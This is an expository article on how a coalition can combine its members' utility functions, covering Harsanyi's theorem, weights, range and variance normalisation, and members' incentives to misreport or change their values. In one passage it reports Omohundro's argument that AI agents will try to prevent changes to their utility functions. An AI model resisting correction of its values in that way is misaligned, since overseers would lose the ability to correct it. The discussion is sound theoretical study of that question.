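# Combining agents' utility functions in a coalition, and the incentive to change one's own values

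## Utility functions, group objectives and changes of values

Agents with different preferences often do better by acting together, but to do so they need a procedure for turning those preferences into one choice. Social choice theory and bargaining theory study such procedures. Much of that work represents an agent's preferences with a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome so that the agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected number. A coalition is a group of agents, such as people, firms or computer programs, that acts on one agreed objective or decision procedure. Under almost any procedure, the result depends on what each member values, so a member may find that it would have fared better with different values.

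Suppose a town has three charitable foundations. One cares only about restoring a river, another only about a library, and the third only about a clinic. None can pay for builders alone, so they pool their budgets and hire a manager. Each foundation scores three plans, from 0 for the worst to 10 for the best, and the manager carries out the plan with the highest total.

| Plan | River foundation | Library foundation | Clinic foundation | Total |
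|---|---|---|---|---|
| River first | 10 | 0 | 7 | 17 |
| Library first | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Mixed | 7 | 6 | 10 | 23 |

The mixed plan wins. The river foundation's trustees then work out that if they had given it a 0, it would have received only 16 points and the river plan would have won with 17. They could have given the 0 dishonestly, or they could have resigned in favour of zealots who sincerely think a half-restored river is no better than a dead one and would have given the 0 in good faith. If the library's trustees had expected the zealots, they could have given the mixed plan an 8 instead of their honest 6, and it would have won by 18 to 17.

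### What a utility function records

The river foundation's 7 means that its trustees are indifferent between the mixed plan for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the river plan and a 30% chance of the library plan. Frank Ramsey proposed measuring preferences this way in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took it up in 1944. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates the method with a traveller who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Amsterdam is assigned 0 and Cardiff 1. She then chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that sends her to either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is varied until she is indifferent. If that happens at 3/4, Bangkok's number is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

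A ranking of the cities would carry too little information for this, because its numbers show only their order, not how much better one city is than another. A coin toss between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while a toss between outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Changing the top outcome's number from 5 to 10 leaves the ranking the same but raises the second toss's average to 5, which is higher than the first's.

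The method takes for granted that the traveller judges a gamble by its expected number. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives this from four conditions, or axioms, on her preferences:

- Completeness: she can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she does not prefer A to C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
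- Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, she still does so when both come mixed with the same chance of some third thing.

Her preferences meet all four exactly when some utility function exists such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number.

Each axiom has its critics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual defence of Transitivity is the money pump. Someone whose preferences run in a circle will swap A for B, then B for C, and then pay a little to swap C for A, which leaves her where she began minus the payment. Completeness looks doubtful when the options are very different, such as two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. One objection to Continuity is that many people think no chance of death is small enough to accept for $10, though the same people would cross a street to pick up a dropped $10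 note.

Independence has the best-known counterexample, published by the French economist Maurice Allais in 1953. It uses a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets, one of which is drawn. One option pays $2,400 whichever ticket comes up; the other pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. Many people take the sure $2,400. A second choice removes the $2,400 prize on those 66 tickets from both options, leaving $2,400 on 34 tickets or $2,500 on 33. Many people now choose the $2,500. Independence requires the same preference in both choices, because the 66 tickets pay the same under either option. The theory therefore describes an idealised agent, which people match imperfectly, and results about joint objectives that start from utility functions have the same limit.

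### Why two agents' numbers do not simply add up

The traveller's 0 and 1 were arbitrary. If we put Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 instead, Bangkok, three quarters of the way up, comes out at 4. Every new number is four times the old one plus one. In general, if U is an agent's utility function, a is any positive number and b is any number, then aU + b expresses the same preferences. The expected value of aU + b is a times the expected value of U, plus b, so any two gambles keep their order, and no choice the agent makes could show which version is the right one.

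This does no harm while one agent is choosing for itself. Now suppose that Ann and Bob both have the traveller's preferences, and that there is one ticket to Cardiff and one to Bangkok. If both use the scale from 0 to 1, their total utility is 1.75 whoever goes to Cardiff. If Ann's preferences are put on the scale from 1 to 5 instead, the total is 5.75 if Ann goes to Cardiff but only 5 if Bob does, although nobody's preferences have changed. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, one of them may love Cardiff while the other finds it merely the least bad option, and their preferences over gambles could still be identical. "Add up everyone's utility" is therefore undefined until somebody chooses the scales.

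A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one member better off and none worse off. Identifying one does not require choosing scales for the members' utilities, because it depends only on whether each member's utility goes up or down, which stays the same when a utility function is multiplied by a positive number or has a constant added. The outcomes from which no Pareto improvement is possible form the Pareto frontier. A coalition that stops short of the frontier misses a chance to help at least one member without hurting any other. On the frontier, any change that helps one member hurts another, and the Pareto standard does not determine which member should gain. It would not have helped the manager in the town, since none of the three plans is a Pareto improvement on another.

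To choose among such outcomes, the coalition can adopt a joint objective, which is a utility function built from those of its members. The most common construction multiplies each member's utility function by a positive weight and adds the results: w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi gives conditions under which a group whose choices are consistent has to act this way. Adding a constant to one member's function raises the total for every outcome by the same amount, so it changes no decision. Multiplying the function by a positive number has the same effect as multiplying the member's weight by that number, so choosing the scales also means choosing weights. The foundations did this, perhaps without noticing, when they agreed to score everybody's worst plan 0 and everybody's best plan 10. Other conventions, such as giving every member's scores the same variance,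 would have produced other weights.

A rule that accepted raw utility numbers would not work, because a member could gain influence by multiplying all its scores by a thousand without misstating any preference. Putting every member's scores on a common scale prevents this. A member could still change the pattern of its preferences, either by misreporting them or by actually changing what it values.

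### Declaring false values and adopting new ones

An agent misreports when it declares a utility function other than its own, and self-modifies when it changes the utility function it actually has. The manager sees the same 0 on the falsified form and on the zealots' form, but the two cases affect other decisions differently. Trustees who lied still have their old values and will act on them in every other decision, whereas the zealots will act on the new ones. If a flood then rules out the river plan, the zealots will do nothing to get the mixed plan chosen over the library plan, although the old trustees rated the two 7 points apart. An auditor who could establish what each board really wants would catch the liars but find nothing false in the zealots' form.

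*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) formalises a related distinction. In one of its models, an agent can change its future policy (how it will choose its actions) without changing its utility function or beliefs. In the other, the agent changes its future utility function, and its policy shifts as a result. An agent can lie through its policy alone, without changing its utility function.

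Here, a change of values is worth making if the resulting outcome is better according to the agent's original utility function, the one it held before the change. The new function is a poor standard because it may simply be easier to satisfy. In 2009, Jürgen Schmidhuber also used the original utility function as the standard for the Gödel machine, a program that searches for proofs about possible changes to itself. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reports that he concluded such a machine would rewrite its utility function only after proving the rewrite useful according to its present one.

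That paper also proves the stronger result that an agent in its model, which modifies itself only for a strict increase in value, never chooses to change its utility function. The paper notes that this agrees with Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument that AI agents will try to prevent changes to their utility functions. The river trustees look like a counterexample, since they gain by handing over to zealots.

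The difference lies in how a utility function affects the world. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* models an action as having two parts, one that acts on the environment and one that sets the agent's own next policy or utility function. A new utility function then matters only through what the agent itself does later, so an agent that already chooses its actions well by its present values gains nothing by choosing them by different ones. In a coalition, the manager also responds to the members' utility functions, so a member can affect the outcome just by adopting a new one.

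For a change of values to work as a strategy, the other agents must be able to see it, at least in part, and their response must matter to the agent making it. Even then, an undetectable lie would usually serve the agent better, because the coalition would respond in the same way and the agent would keep its old values for everything else. Self-modification therefore becomes attractive when lies are likely to fail.

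### Three projects and one budget of effort

The town's table has only three plans, so small changes in a member's values mostly have no effect. The effects are easier to compute in an example with a continuous range of options. Three members share one unit of effort, and each cares about a different project. Member i's utility is xᵢ, the progress of project i. The coalition can choose any x₁, x₂ and x₃ for which x₁² + x₂² + x₃² is at most 1. The square of xᵢ is the effort that project i uses, so a quarter of the effort moves a project forward by 0.5 and all of it moves the project forward by 1. The coalition can also spend effort on setting a project back, which makes xᵢ negative. The example assumes that the members pool their effort and concerns only how they divide it among the projects.

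The available outcomes fill a ball of radius 1. The Pareto frontier is the part of the ball's surface where no xᵢ is negative. Inside the ball, some effort is unused, and the coalition could use it to advance a project. Where an xᵢ is negative, the coalition could stop the sabotage, which would help member i without hurting the others.

Now give the members positive weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, so that the coalition maximises w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃. Think of w and x as two arrows from the same point. The sum equals the length of w, times the length of x, times the cosine of the angle between them. The coalition cannot make x longer than 1, and no cosine exceeds 1, so the best x is the arrow of length 1 that points the same way as w:

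x = w / √(w₁² + w₂² + w₃²)

Each member gets their weight divided by the length of the weight vector. With equal weights of 1, the length is √3, so every member gets 0.577 from a third of the effort. With weights of 2, 1 and 1, the length is √6, so the members get 0.816, 0.408 and 0.408, and the favoured project takes two thirds of the effort. Only the ratios between the weights matter, since doubling all three also doubles the length. These results depend on diminishing returns. If progress were proportional to effort, every division of the effort would give the same total under equal weights, and a member with even slightly more weight than the others would get all the effort.

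Suppose the coalition keeps all the weights at 1 and adds up whatever utility functions its members hold, without rescaling. Member 1 comes to dislike the other two projects half as much as it likes its own, so its utility function becomes x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃. The total is then x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃, which is equivalent to using weights of 2, 1 and 1, and the coalition moves to 0.816, 0.408 and 0.408. Judged by its original utility function, x₁, member 1 gains from the change, going from 0.577 to 0.816, while the other two members each fall from 0.577 to 0.408.

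If member 1 had instead come to care only about project 2, the total would have been 2x₂ + x₃, and the outcome would have been 0, 0.894 and 0.447. That outcome has a utility of 0.894 under member 1's new utility function, well above the 0.577 it started with. But it has a utility of 0 under the original function, so member 1 has no incentive to make the change, even if it would be satisfied with the result afterwards.

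## Why a consistent group maximises a weighted sum

A coalition could combine its members' utility functions in many ways, such as multiplying them together or counting only the utility of the worst-off member. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, showed that it must use a weighted sum if it meets two requirements. The first is that the group's preferences over gambles satisfy the same axioms as each member's, so that the group also has a utility function. The second, Pareto Indifference, is that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is.

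The result has also been used to argue for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) point out in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took the summing for granted. They credit Harsanyi with the first compelling arguments for it. Amartya Sen objected that a utility function built from choices between gambles need not measure well-being, so a sum of such functions need not be a sum of well-being. A coalition can set this dispute aside because it only has to choose on its members' behalf, and for that it needs only their preferences.

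### The proof

The proof uses the town's three foundations. Each plan is a point whose coordinates are the three foundations' scores, so the river plan is (10, 0, 7), the library plan is (0, 10, 0) and the mixed plan is (7, 6, 10). A gamble is also a point, whose coordinates are the foundations' expected scores. Mixing two options always gives a point on the straight line between them. A coin toss between the river plan and the library plan gives the halfway point, (5, 5, 3.5), and raising the chance of the river plan to 70% gives the point 70% of the way from the library plan to the river plan.

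If two gambles have the same point, every member is indifferent between them, so by Pareto Indifference the group is too. The group's utility therefore depends only on a gamble's point.

The group also satisfies the axioms, so its utility for a gamble is the average of its utilities for the possible results, weighted by their chances. If W(a) is the group's utility at point a, and t is the chance of a in a gamble between a and b, then

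W(ta + (1 − t)b) = tW(a) + (1 − t)W(b)

In other words, the group's utility changes at a steady rate along any straight line. With two members, we could draw W as a surface above a flat map of the points, and the surface would have to be a tilted plane. A plane has one fixed slope in each direction, and the same holds for any number of members:

W = c + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Here u₁ to uₙ are the members' utilities at the point. The slopes w₁ to wₙ are the weights, and the constant c does not affect any decision.

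A fourth plan for the town does a little of everything and scores 5, 5 and 3.5. Each foundation is indifferent between this plan and the coin toss. With equal weights, the river plan totals 17 and the library plan 10, so the toss is worth 13.5 to the group, the same as the fourth plan. A manager who valued the fourth plan at 15 because it spreads the benefits more evenly would prefer it to the toss, although no foundation does.

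*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) reports that Harsanyi's proof contains a mistake, which led later writers to produce various other proofs. *More on Harsanyi's Utilitarian Cardinal Welfare Theorem* describes the problem more mildly, saying that he made implicit assumptions the result does not need. Peitler and Schlag use a table with a row for each member and a column for each option, and they show that the group's row must be a weighted sum of the members' rows. Their approach shows that the theorem restricts a group only if the group has enough options. With the town's original three plans, whatever preferences the group has, some set of weights reproduces them, though some of the weights may be negative. The fourth plan changes this, because the group's utility for it follows from the group's utilities for the river and library plans.

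### Zero and negative weights

Pareto Indifference applies only when every member is indifferent between two options, so it cannot stop a group from working against one of its members. In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pivato explains what stronger conditions add.

| Condition on the group | What it requires | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto Indifference | If every member is indifferent between p and q, so is the group | Any sign |
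| Semistrong Pareto | If every member finds p at least as good as q, so does the group | Zero or positive |
| Strong Pareto | The same, and if some member also strictly prefers p, so does the group | Positive |

If a change raises one member's utility by 1 and leaves the others' unchanged, it raises the group's utility by that member's weight. So the weight must be positive if the group is required to prefer the change, but it can be zero if the group is only required not to oppose it.

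These conditions apply to gambles as well as plans, so they rule out some rankings of the town's three original plans even though none is a Pareto improvement on another. Every foundation prefers the mixed plan, at 7, 6 and 10, to a coin toss between the other two, at 5, 5 and 3.5. A group that ranked the mixed plan last would also rank it below the toss, which would violate Strong Pareto, so no set of positive weights can put it last.

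In the three-project example, weights of 1, 1 and 0 give the members 0.707, 0.707 and 0. Lowering the third weight to −1 gives them 0.577, 0.577 and −0.577. The coalition now puts a third of its effort into setting project 3 back, which leaves the two favoured members worse off. They would have no reason to want this unless they cared about the third member's failure for its own sake, in which case their utility functions would already include it.

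Suppose a hundred people have formed a group with equal weights, and a newcomer wants the opposite of what the group wants: the newcomer's utility function is minus the sum of theirs. Anything that helps one of the hundred without hurting the others hurts the newcomer, so there are no Pareto improvements left. The group can still make decisions, because the Pareto conditions only require it to prefer Pareto improvements where they exist, and do not forbid other changes.

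If each of the hundred has a weight of 1 and the newcomer has a weight of w, the joint objective is (1 − w) times the sum of the hundred's utility functions. If w is below 1, the group acts exactly as it did before the newcomer arrived. If w is 1, the group is indifferent between all options, and if w is above 1, it chooses whatever the hundred collectively like least. Strong Pareto allows all three cases. The hundred would do better to leave the newcomer out, since it could gain from joining only if they collectively lost.

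A group might also break the conditions slightly, through carelessness or because it has other concerns. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if a group nearly satisfies Pareto Indifference, its utility function is still close to a weighted sum, and that the converse also holds.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not determine the weights. Any positive weights satisfy Strong Pareto, including a million for one member and 1 for everyone else. Peitler and Schlag need further axioms to determine them, including one requiring that the group's ranking not depend on which member holds which preferences.

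Sometimes even a complete record of the group's preferences would not reveal its weights. In the town with its original plans, equal weights give totals of 17, 10 and 23. Weights of 2.2, 1.85 and 0.5 give 25.5, 18.5 and 31.5, which are the same totals with 8.5 added to each. A manager using either set would make the same choice between any two gambles, so it would be pointless to ask whether the clinic counts for half as much as it should. Pivato gives a condition under which the weights are fixed, apart from multiplying them all by the same number. For each member, there must be two gambles where that member prefers one and everyone else is indifferent. The three-project example meets this condition, because the coalition can advance one project and leave the others where they are.

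### Dividing a cake

Suppose Alice and Bob each want as much of a cake as possible, and half a cake is worth exactly half as much to each of them as a whole one. If Alice gets a share x and Bob the rest, their joint objective is

w_A x + w_B(1 − x)

Whoever has the larger weight gets everything, as would happen in the three-project example without diminishing returns. If the weights are equal, the group is indifferent between all divisions, so no weights make it prefer an even split to every other division.

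Being indifferent between splitting a cake and giving it all to one person is weaker than wanting to share it. If cutting the cake wastes 1% of it, an even split totals only 0.99, so the group prefers to give the whole cake to either Alice or Bob. If Bob sits slightly further away and carrying his slice over reduces the total even slightly, Alice gets the whole cake.

Alice and Bob could toss a coin before handing over control, then build an agent that serves only the winner. Each would expect half a cake, and a biased coin could produce any other expected division. But the loser would have a strong incentive to back out after the toss, and if the deal held, the agent would ignore the loser's interests from then on. The merged agent would also have no reason of its own to prefer the toss, because an expected-utility maximiser values a toss at the average of its possible results and so never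 prefers it to both of them.

Another reply is that hardly anyone values cake this way. If a share x is worth √x, equal weights give each of them half, and weights of 2 and 1 give Alice four fifths. (This is the three-project example with only two projects, because progress there is the square root of effort.) The Pareto frontier is now curved, and each point on it is the group's single best outcome for some ratio of weights. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, a paper about two parties building a machine to act for both, Critch (2017) suggests that the parties could bend any flat stretches of the frontier by making a tiny adjustment to their utility functions.

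Alice and Bob may also do well out of equal weights if their utilities are linear, provided they face many decisions. Suppose that in half of all cases, the same work makes either 1.2 cakes for Alice or 1 for Bob, and in the other half it makes either 1 for Alice or 1.2 for Bob. An agent with equal weights always serves whoever can have 1.2, so each expects 0.6 of a cake per case. Splitting the work evenly every time would give them only 0.55 each. Because their utilities are linear, neither minds getting everything in half the cases and nothing in the rest. But if the work always makes 1.2 cakes for Alice or 1 for Bob, equal weights give her everything, and Bob would have to negotiate 1.2 times her weight just to make the two options tie. The arrangement therefore works only if they can predict fairly well, before they fix the weights, how much cake the work will make for each of them.

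Diminishing returns seem the more dependable reply, because they do not require Alice and Bob to foresee anything. They do not help when Alice and Bob want something that cannot be divided, such as a single seat on a board.

### Fairness and the independence axiom

One could also question the axioms. Perhaps a group should be allowed to prefer the coin toss simply because it is fair. Suppose it ranks options by multiplying Alice's expected share by Bob's, as Nash's bargaining solution does in a case like this one. The group then prefers the toss to either of its possible results, because giving everything to one person scores 1 × 0 = 0, while the toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the same as an even split.

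It respects Pareto Indifference, because its score depends only on what Alice and Bob expect to get, but it violates Independence. The group is indifferent between giving the cake to Alice and giving it to Bob. Independence requires it to remain indifferent when we mix each option with the same 50% chance of Bob getting the cake. The first option then becomes the coin toss, and the second still gives Bob the cake for certain. So the toss should be no better than giving the cake to Bob, yet the group prefers the toss.

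The mathematician Scott Garrabrant takes this as a reason to reject Independence. He argues that rational agents should be able to build a value such as fairness into an agreement and keep to it later. The agreement may even be one they never made but would have made given the chance.

If Alice wins the toss, handing her the cake scores 0, while another toss would score 0.25. A group that considered only the options ahead of it would therefore toss again, and keep tossing. To avoid this, it has to remember that Alice won under a procedure it had adopted and treat the result as binding. Garrabrant's position depends on that kind of commitment. Defenders of Independence may find it odd that two groups with identical members and options should act differently because of an old agreement, but people who keep promises also let past agreements determine what they do.

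The group could keep Independence and treat "Alice gets the cake after a fair toss" as a better outcome than "Alice gets the cake by decree" only if Alice or Bob cared about the difference. If they care only about cake, both are indifferent between the two outcomes, so Pareto Indifference requires the group to be indifferent too. A group that wants fairness when its members do not must therefore give up either Independence or Pareto Indifference.

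In any single decision, a group that gives up Independence and multiplies expected shares still ends up on the Pareto frontier. Critch proves that when the parties can randomise between policies, every Pareto optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of their expected utilities, with weights that are zero or positive. The group's choice therefore still maximises a weighted sum, but the weights now depend on the options. If the same work makes two cakes for Alice or one for Bob, the group gives Alice one cake and Bob half a cake, which a weighted sum also permits if Bob's weight is twice Alice's. In the original example their weights were equal. A group that obeyed Independence would have to use the same ratio of weights in both cases.

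### Members with different beliefs

So far, everyone has agreed on the chances. Suppose now that a light will come on, either red or green. Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. They could split the cake evenly, which is worth 0.5 to each, or give it all to whoever is right. Both value that bet at 0.9 of a cake, so both prefer it.

A group with equal weights and a single probability for red is indifferent between the bet and an even split, whatever that probability is. One of the two members will get one cake either way, so the total is 1, the same as for an even split. Both members, however, strictly prefer the bet.

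Changing the weights cannot fix this in general. Strong Pareto requires the group to rank gambles that affect only Alice's share of the cake as she does, so the group must think red 90% likely. It also requires the group to rank gambles that affect only Bob's share as he does, so the group must think red 10% likely, but it cannot assign both probabilities to red.

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser published an impossibility theorem about this problem in 1979. Peitler and Schlag also cite two papers by Philippe Mongin, from 1995 and 1998, which show that a group cannot in general satisfy the Pareto condition and also maximise expected utility with one set of probabilities. The solutions Peitler and Schlag list weaken either the rationality axioms or the Pareto condition. There is a case for weakening the Pareto condition here. Alice and Bob agree on the bet only because they disagree about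 the light, and at least one of them is badly wrong about the odds. An adviser who knew the true odds might give their agreement little weight.

Critch keeps the Pareto condition and lets each party judge by its own beliefs. In his example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will see a cake, which may look red or green to its sensors. Alice is 90% sure it will look red, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. They could bet on the colour, with Alice getting the whole cake if it looks red and Bob getting it if it looks green. A robot that weights their utilities equally won't carry out this bet, because splitting the cake gives a total utility of 40 and giving it all to one of them gives only 30. If their utilities were linear, the robot would be indifferent and might carry out the bet by breaking the tie according to the colour.

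| Alice's share of the total weight | What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, below 1/3 | Gives Bob the whole cake | 0 | 30 |
| Fixed, between 1/3 and 2/3 | Splits the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Fixed, above 2/3 | Gives Alice the whole cake | 30 | 0 |
| Starts at 1/2 and shifts with the colour | Gives the cake to whoever predicted the colour | 27 | 27 |

At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot may choose between two of these actions, but one party still expects at most 20, so fixed weights cannot match the bet.

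The machine updates each party's weight by multiplying the original weight by the probability that party's beliefs gave to everything the machine has observed so far, given what the machine has done. It then picks the action with the highest weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, each calculated using that party's own beliefs. If the weights start at 0.5 each and the cake looks red, Alice's becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, while a split scores 0.45 × 20 + 0.05 × 20 = 10. If the cake looks green, the same calculation favours Bob.

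Milder disagreements add up over time. Suppose the machine makes an observation every day, and Alice always gives red a 60% chance while Bob gives it 40%. Each red multiplies the ratio of her weight to his by 1.5, and each green divides it by 1.5. Once reds outnumber greens by ten, her weight is about 58 times his.

Critch proves the rule by imagining a coin whose odds match the parties' weights. If it lands on Alice's side, the world works as she believes and her utility function is the one to maximise, and likewise for Bob. A policy is Pareto optimal for the two of them exactly when, for some weighting of the coin, it is the best policy for a single agent who cannot see how the coin landed. That agent would learn about the coin from its observations. After seeing red, it would raise the probability of Alice's side from 50% to 90% and give her utility function correspondingly more weight.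 If the parties share the same beliefs, observations give the agent no evidence about the coin, so it maximises the fixed weighted sum of Harsanyi's theorem.

Alice gets more of what she wants because she predicted the colours better. Bob accepted this arrangement because he expected to be the one who benefited, and both of them would have expected less from fixed weights. He may regret agreeing once the cake looks red, so the machine must be able to carry out the original policy even if he asks to renegotiate. Garrabrant's fair coin toss needs the same kind of commitment.

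The result also assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob had seen something that Alice had not, his confidence would be evidence for her, and she might prefer to give up some weight in exchange for what he knew. The rule also does not determine the starting weights. Critch notes that serving one party and ignoring the other is also Pareto optimal, though nobody would expect two nations to agree to it. He adds that the parties might overstate how well they would do without a deal to get a higher starting weight, or misreport their beliefs to make it look as though they have more at stake in the machine's decisions.

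## Setting the weights by rescaling each utility function

Harsanyi's theorem allows any positive weights, so the members still have to choose them. In one approach, the coalition uses only the utility functions themselves, rescaling each one until all have the same spread and then adding them up. The town's foundations did this when they scored every board's worst plan 0 and its best plan 10. This is a form of normalisation, and the two measures of spread with the most support are the range and the variance.

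### The two formulas

Range normalisation subtracts the utility of a member's worst option and divides by the distance from worst to best:

Rᵢ(x) = (Uᵢ(x) − min Uᵢ) / (max Uᵢ − min Uᵢ)

After rescaling, each member's worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1. Suppose Ann's chance of getting her favourite option instead of her least favourite rises by 10 percentage points, while Bob's chance of getting his favourite instead of his least favourite falls by 10. Under this rule, the two changes cancel out.

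Variance normalisation also needs a probability p(x) for each option. A member's average utility is μᵢ = Σ p(x)Uᵢ(x), and its variance is σᵢ² = Σ p(x)(Uᵢ(x) − μᵢ)². The rescaled function is

Vᵢ(x) = (Uᵢ(x) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

The divisor σᵢ is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Dividing by it gives the same result whatever scale a member uses for its utilities. Abram Demski's *Comparing Utilities*, an overview of ways to combine utility functions, says to divide by the variance itself, but that would not work. Multiplying a utility function by 10 multiplies its variance by 100, so dividing by the variance would make the rescaled function a tenth as large. A member could then gain influence by declaring all its utilities a thousand times smaller.

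Economists call the sum of range-normalised functions relative utilitarianism. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) showed that it is the only rule that satisfies a weakened version of Kenneth Arrow's axioms. Arrow had proved that no method of combining individual rankings meets his original axioms, each of which seems reasonable, unless one person dictates the result. One of them, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the group's ranking of A and B to depend only on how the members rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens mainly weaken this axiom, so that the group's ranking can also depend on how strongly the members prefer one to the other.

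A passage at the start of Dhillon and Mertens's abstract explains that we have to compare A and B with other options to judge whether Ann prefers A to B more strongly than Bob prefers B to A. Range normalisation compares A and B with each member's best and worst options, so the group's choice between them can depend on options that nobody expects to win.

### A lie that works under both rules

Three members have to choose between A, B and C. Their range-normalised utilities are:

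| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Member 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Member 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.3 |

B wins narrowly. If member 1 declares a utility of 0 for B, B's total drops to 1.5 and A wins with 2.0. Member 1 then gets an outcome it values at 1 instead of 0.6. Any declared utility below 0.5 would also have made A win. Member 2 cannot retaliate, because it already gives B the highest possible score and A the lowest.

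Member 1 faces no penalty for the lie, because its range depends only on its best and worst options and it can place everything in between wherever it likes. Demski believes that, in the extreme, the best strategy is to choose a threshold, then give 1 to every option above it and 0 to every option below it. If everyone does this, the result is approval voting, in which voters mark each option as acceptable or not and the option that the most voters find acceptable wins.

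Variance normalisation does penalise exaggeration. With the three options equally likely, the standard deviation is 0.411 for member 1's honest utilities and 0.471 for the exaggerated ones (1, 0 and 0), so the rule divides the exaggerated function by a larger number. In the scores below, each member's worst option is set to 0, which only adds a constant to each function and changes no decision.

| Member 1's report | Its score for A | Its score for B | Total for A | Total for B |
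|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2.43 | 1.46 | 4.88 | 5.07 |
| B declared worthless | 2.12 | 0 | 4.57 | 3.61 |

The lie lowers member 1's score for A from 2.43 to 2.12, but A still wins. A contest between A and B depends on the gap between member 1's scores for them, which the lie widens from 0.97 to 2.12. In exchange, member 1 gives up its influence over whether C beats B, which doesn't matter because C was never going to win. A's score falls only when measured from the worst option. Measured from the average, as in the formula, it rises from 1.14 to 1.41.

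Member 1 could do better still by reporting that C lies exactly halfway between A and B, which would mean claiming to prefer C, its least favorite option, to B. The gap between A and B would then be 2.45, the largest that any report can produce with three equally likely options.

### Why anyone would prefer the variance

The choice of measure might seem arbitrary. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, note that Amartya Sen and Andrew Sepielli each argued against range normalisation by pointing to alternatives that looked just as fair, such as making the distance from the worst option to the average the same for every member, or the distance from the average to the best.

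They reject both alternatives because each treats a function and its mirror image differently. Suppose one member values nine options at 1 and the tenth at 0, and another has the opposite preferences. The distance from average to best is 0.1 for the first member and 0.9 for the second, so equalising these distances gives the first nine times the weight, with no obvious justification.

The range passes this test but has another problem. The paper is mostly about a person who is unsure which moral theory is correct and weights each theory by its probability. The theories take the place of a coalition's members, and the mathematics is the same. Suppose Sophie gives a 1% chance to a theory that forbids all lying and 99% to a form of utilitarianism whose best outcome is ten billion happy lives and whose worst is ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family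 by lying.

Under range normalisation, telling the lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as moving from the best outcome to the worst is on the utilitarian one. If the lie would save four people, saving them is worth about four units out of a utilitarian range of twenty billion. The combined ranking would therefore favour not lying even if Sophie gave the absolutist theory only a one in a hundred million chance of being right.

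The advantage comes from sorting every option into two groups, as member 1 did by exaggerating. A member that values half of its options at 0 and half at 1 has a standard deviation of 0.5, so variance normalisation puts its two groups 2 apart. A member with a thousand options that values 998 of them at 0.5, one at 0 and one at 1 has a standard deviation of only 0.022, so its best and worst options end up 44.7 apart. Range normalisation would put the best and worst options the same distance apart for both members.

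Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord then try to say precisely what equal influence means. A member with the same score for every option has no influence, so they measure influence by how far a member's scores are from being flat. For member 1's scores of 1, 0.6 and 0, the answer depends on how we measure distance:

- If only the largest single change counts, the best approach is to move every score to 0.5. The distance is 0.5, which is half the range.
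- If we add up the changes, the best approach is to move every score to the median, 0.6. The distance is 1.0, which is proportional to the average deviation from the median.
- If we square the changes, add them and take the square root, as in ordinary geometry, the best approach is to move every score to the mean. The distance is 0.71, which is proportional to the standard deviation.

Ordinary distance therefore favours variance normalisation. Mathematical taste might lead someone to pick a different distance, so the paper adds an argument from voting power. If we add a tiny bit of weight to one member without knowing anything about the others, the chance that this tips the decision from B to A is proportional to the gap between that member's scores for A and B. If we want every member to have the same chance of tipping a decision, we should equalise the average gap between pairs of options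 across members.

But members also care how much they gain when they tip a decision, and that gain is proportional to the same gap. The expected benefit is therefore proportional to the gap squared. The average squared gap between two randomly drawn options is twice the variance, so giving every member the same expected benefit requires equal variances. Equal expected benefit seems the better interpretation of equal influence, since a member would trade ten trivial victories for one important one.

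### When honesty pays

The case for normalising variance goes back to Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Geometric reasons for normalising variance to aggregate preferences* (2013). Part of its appeal is a result about honest reporting, which depends on certain conditions, and accounts of those conditions differ. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Stuart Armstrong says Cotton-Barratt showed that the rule resists lying in certain circumstances, when a member does not know what the others' utility functions will be. Demski calls it strategy-proof provided that all the voters share beliefs about the outcomes' probabilities.

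Shared beliefs alone are not enough. If all three members in the A, B, C example know one another's utilities, they have the same beliefs about the vote, but member 1 still gains by lying. Strategy-proofness in its usual sense is also a much stronger property, because it requires that no member ever gain by lying, whatever the others report.

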